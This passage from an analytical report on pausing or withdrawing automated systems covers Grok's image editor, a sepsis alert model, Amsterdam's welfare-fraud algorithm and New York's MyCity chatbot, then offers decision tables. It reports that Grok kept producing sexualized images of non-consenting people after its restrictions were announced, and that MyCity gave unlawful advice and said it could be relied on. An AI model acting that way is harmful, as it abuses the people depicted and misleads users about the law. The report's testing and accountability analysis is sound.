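Nine Reuters reporters then tested whether the restrictions worked by submitting clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling Grok that the person pictured had not agreed to the edit. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) shortly after the announcement and for 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. By then, Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer such images, so the restrictions seem to have reduced public harassment there while still letting users make the images in private.

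Even the fall in public images is hard to credit entirely to X. The practice had spread as a fashion and may have faded on its own, especially once news coverage and police interest made it risky. Repeating a fixed set of test requests every week, on every version of the product, would avoid this problem because the number of requests wouldn't depend on how popular the abuse was. It would also have revealed the gap between X and the separate app before journalists found it.

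Regulators acted at about the same time, which makes it harder still to say what caused X to change course:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, and later restored access after X offered assurances.
- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12.
- California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, the day of X's second restriction.
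- The European Commission opened proceedings against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms.

The national blocks were the only measures that immediately stopped ordinary access to the whole service, but people could get round them with software that disguises their location. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for something harmless. Investigations are slower, and opening one doesn't establish that a company broke the law, but investigators can demand internal records that outside testers never see. The Commission's case covers whether X properly assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's functions in the EU. To answer that, X would need dated documents showing who considered this kind of abuse and what they decided to do about it.

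## Case reports: systems paused or withdrawn

Stopping a system that a hospital or welfare office relies on can also cause harm, whereas most people can manage without Grok's image editor. A hospital in Michigan decided within weeks to stop using its system, Amsterdam decided after a three-month pilot, and New York City took almost two years.

### A sepsis alert paused during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 set off an alert. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses said they were getting too many.

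*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the increase in alerts at four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients who set off an alert therefore rose from 9 to 21 percent.

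Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the extra alerts to concept drift, a change in what the model's inputs meant. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, and the pandemic altered that relationship. Wong and colleagues instead point to a change in the patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

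Cancelled surgery can explain less than half of the rise in the share. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the daily count would have stayed at 953 and the share would have reached only 14 percent, not 21. The rest must come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear from their figures how much each contributed.

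The hospital didn't need to settle this before it acted, because even correct alerts are a burden when nobody has time to answer them. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, makes this point in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh also co-wrote both papers, so the accounts are not independent. A daily count of alerts could also have given some warning, since the share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals had already reached 15 percent a week earlier.

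Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, but Michigan later used it again. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan used the original version for live alerts until a new one replaced it, apparently in November 2024. They don't say when the alerts resumed or what evidence Michigan required first.

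That omission matters because the model had performed poorly before the pandemic. In a study of 38,455 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, summarized by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. The end of the first COVID-19 wave may have reduced the number of alerts, but it would not have made the model better at detecting sepsis.

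Epic began work on the new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The 2026 study found it more accurate than the original at all four health systems tested. But when the cut-off was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 percent of the patients it flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 20 to 26 percent elsewhere. That cut-off ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. In August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

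### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, have more of them end in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city pursued these goals.

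The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed the project before the pilot, partly because its members feared discrimination. To address such concerns, the city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

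How unfair the first model looked depended on the measure, as these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the top row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The gap is 4 points on that measure and 18 points on the false-positive rate, in the middle row. The false-positive rate is the relevant measure for an honest applicant, because the city's measure divides by everyone, including applicants who did need investigating. In these data, those applicants made up about 60 percent of the non-Dutch group and 47 percent of the Dutch group.

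To correct the bias, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to non-Western applicants who had needed no investigation and less to those who had needed one, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap by nationality on the city's measure, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at this point that it had designed a fair system.

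From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened every incoming application. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register had said that it would decide after the pilot whether "this way of working is better for Amsterdam citizens". In late November the city announced that it was shelving Smart Check because bias had returned, now against different groups, and the model had not delivered the promised improvement.

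The case for stopping was good but not overwhelming. A ratio of 1.22 can arise by chance in a short pilot. If 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low, because more than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas the manual process flagged only around 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy and would probably have fixed the excess of investigations, though it might not have removed the new bias.

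Manual screening was also biased. Before Smart Check, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, so ending the pilot did not necessarily make screening fairer for women. Because the model completely replaced manual screening during the pilot, the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. It could have done so by sending a random quarter of applications to caseworkers.

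### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 reporters found that it was giving unlawful advice. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

New York City kept its business chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and a spokesperson told Engadget that thousands of people had already received accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). The city added more prominent warnings to the page, telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when reporters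 asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A warning is a weak remedy here anyway, because people consult such a service when they don't know the law.

The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept, but in March 2025 it also expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When asked about disposing of business waste, it once replied that it had no information, then answered in detail when asked the same question again. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. Officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of its beta (trial) phase.

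The auditors and the city disagreed about how often users were dissatisfied. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71 percent dissatisfaction among those who gave ratings. The city reported about 2 percent, which counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. Neither figure measures accuracy. The city claimed at least 95 percent accuracy, but the auditors calculated 85 to 93 percent for August when they counted every question asked. If staff had checked 200 random answers against the law and found 20 wrong, they could have estimated the error rate at 10 percent, give or take about 4 points.

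The city withdrew the chatbot for budget reasons. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested cutting it to save money after reading the reporters' work, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By February 4 the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its main website. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes growing use of AI under the same mayor, so the withdrawal was not a general retreat from the technology.

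The city could have done this 22 months earlier with little inconvenience to users, because business owners could still have read the more than 2,000 web pages the chatbot was supposed to draw on. Nobody seems to have counted how many business owners followed its bad advice in the meantime.

### Why organizations abandon systems

New York's long delay may be more typical than Michigan's quick decision. Richards and colleagues found few responses to incidents, and most of those were reactions from victims, politicians and others, or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained. Of the 163 reports that the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses, only about five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. One of these concerned a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old child. These statements promised improvement but did not say what the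 organization had learned or would do differently.

Other responses shifted the blame. After a sepsis model made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor it to their own practice. A handful of cases provide tentative evidence that organizations get better treatment than individuals when harmed.

Two studies examine systems that organizations stopped using. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases and found a common sequence: people discover a harm, diagnose it, publicize it and argue with the system's owner before the owner decides what to do. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused, for reasons that included poor results, legal challenges and public criticism. Both studies selected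 cases by outcome and left out systems that survived public criticism, so criticism may fail most of the time even if it preceded most cancellations. To find out what makes organizations stop, researchers would need to follow systems from the first report of harm, including those that stayed in use.

### Is a shutdown a failure of planning?

Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 affected the sepsis score in a way no hospital could have planned for. The pause therefore doesn't prove that the team planned badly, though people often read shutdowns that way. The hospital had a committee with the authority to switch the alerts off, but had planned less well for the model's ordinary performance, which was poor long before the pause.

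Amsterdam had planned for a shutdown as one possible outcome. The city ran a limited pilot, measured the result and stopped. Better planning might have prevented some of the problems, such as the low cut-off and the missing comparison group, but a live pilot would be pointless if its results could never lead the city to stop. If a city runs ten sensible pilots, each with a 30 percent chance of failing in live use, it should expect to end about three of them. If it has never ended any, its criteria are probably too lenient.

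New York's case comes closest to supporting the claim, though the city's failure was keeping the chatbot running. The city apparently set no standard for the chatbot to meet and no deadline for meeting it, so the trial could go on indefinitely. Managers who expect to be blamed for any shutdown have a reason to leave trials open-ended. A fairer test of planning is how quickly an organization acts on good evidence of harm, and whether people still get the service they need afterwards.

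### Weighing the harm against the cost of stopping

A pause can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 4,000 eligible people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply for benefits after the resettlement programme begins. For simplicity, assume that only people in group B have foreign documents. The tool wrongly flags 10 percent of group A and 14 percent of group B, and each wrong flag delays payment by six weeks. The old manual process wrongly picks out 10 percent of both groups and takes half a week longer for every application.

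| Option | Delay from wrong flags | Delay from slower handling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool running | 3,240 weeks | None | 3,240 weeks |
| Handle only foreign documents manually | 2,916 weeks | 150 weeks | 3,066 weeks |
| Pause the whole tool | 3,000 weeks | 2,500 weeks | 5,500 weeks |

Pausing the whole tool causes the longest total delay, and even group B would wait a total of 1,100 weeks instead of 840. For this reason, the narrower steps in the previous section usually come first.

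Totals like these can mislead when some harms are much worse than others. A half-week delay is a nuisance to most households, but six weeks without money could get a family evicted, and paying the arrears later won't undo that. If the agency counts only the six-week delays, a full pause is better than carrying on because it reduces them from 540 to 500. Restricting the tool is still best because it reduces them to 486. But if the agency couldn't isolate the affected applications, it would have to decide how many short delays to accept to prevent one long one.

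When the possible harm is death or serious injury, the organization should pause the system before confirming the problem. If a model that recommends drug doses may have begun suggesting fatal ones, two days of manual checking by pharmacists is justified even if the alarm is probably false. But if being without the system would be just as dangerous, the hospital needs to keep it running under close supervision until a substitute is ready.

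If nobody can measure the harm a system does, the organization can't calculate whether to keep it running. Continuing by default favours whoever benefits from the system. It is better to set a deadline for getting the missing data, limit the system's use until then, and withdraw it if the deadline passes without it. New York, for example, could have set a three-month deadline for its chatbot to pass a check of randomly chosen answers.

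Better measurement can't fix a system whose purpose is wrong. A team can check for this problem by asking whether people would still object if the system made no mistakes. A version of Smart Check that didn't wrongly flag women should satisfy someone who opposes it only for that reason, but not someone who thinks a city shouldn't score welfare applicants for suspicion at all. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud is a difficult question, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better. A team should settle whether the system's purpose is acceptable at the kickoff, because objections to the purpose are just as strong before launch as after it.

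### Conditions for pausing and withdrawing

The cases suggest the following conditions, which a team could copy into its harm register and adapt.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible harm is plausible, and a substitute is available | Pause immediately and investigate afterwards |
| The system does more harm than the fallback would, and narrower steps have failed or would take too long | Pause |
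| Staff can't keep up with the system's output | Raise the cut-off if that is safe, otherwise pause |
| Monitoring has stopped working | Limit use and set a deadline, then withdraw if nobody can restore it |
| A fair live trial shows no worthwhile improvement on the old process | Withdraw, or allow one more trial if there is a specific flaw to fix |
| The purpose is unacceptable even without errors | Withdraw |

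Some organizations have fewer options than the table implies. Davis and colleagues note that a vendor's licence may forbid a hospital from recalibrating a model, which can leave the hospital to either tolerate the drift or switch the model off. They also say it is an open question when a change in fairness alone should lead to a pause. The benefits example suggests comparing the affected group's outcomes with those it would have under the fallback, instead of acting on the size of the gap alone.

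A pause needs an end date, or it can turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on. On that date, the owner should restart the system, withdraw it or explain in writing why the pause must continue.

### Restarting

A fall in complaints during a pause is no reason to restart, since a system that is switched off generates none. Before the benefits agency turns its tool back on, it should meet these conditions:

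1. Investigators have identified the cause, and engineers have either fixed it or shown that it no longer applies.
2. The tool has passed a silent test on current applications, in which it produces scores that caseworkers can't see. If it wrongly flags 80 of 800 eligible people in group B over four weeks, its rate is 10 percent, give or take 2 points, which rules out the earlier 14 percent.
3. Staff have reviewed the decisions that the faulty version influenced and paid people what they are owed.
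4. The tool restarts on a small share of applications, with a stricter trigger than before and the manual process still running.
5. Caseworkers know what went wrong and what has changed. Davis and colleagues warn that a banner on the screen may not be enough to explain the return of a paused model.

If the pause followed a false alarm, the agency can skip the repair and the review of past decisions, but it should still run the silent test, because the mix of applications may have changed during the pause.

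### The fallback service

A fallback has to handle the real workload. If the agency receives 2,000 applications a week and caseworkers can process only 1,500 by hand, an eight-week pause leaves 4,000 households waiting. The agency could deal with the most urgent cases first, bring in trained staff from other offices, or pay applicants provisionally and check their documents later. Provisional payment shifts most of the burden of the failure from the applicants to the agency, but it is fair only if the agency doesn't later demand large repayments from people who applied honestly.

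A system is also harder to test once people depend on it. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently before relying on either, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position can't easily find out whether its clinicians would do as well without the model.

The benefits agency can avoid this by always sending a small random share of applications, perhaps 5 percent, through the manual process. This keeps caseworkers in practice and gives the agency a current estimate of the manual process's error rate for each group. The agency would then know before any emergency whether switching the tool off would help group B. Amsterdam couldn't learn this about women from its pilot.
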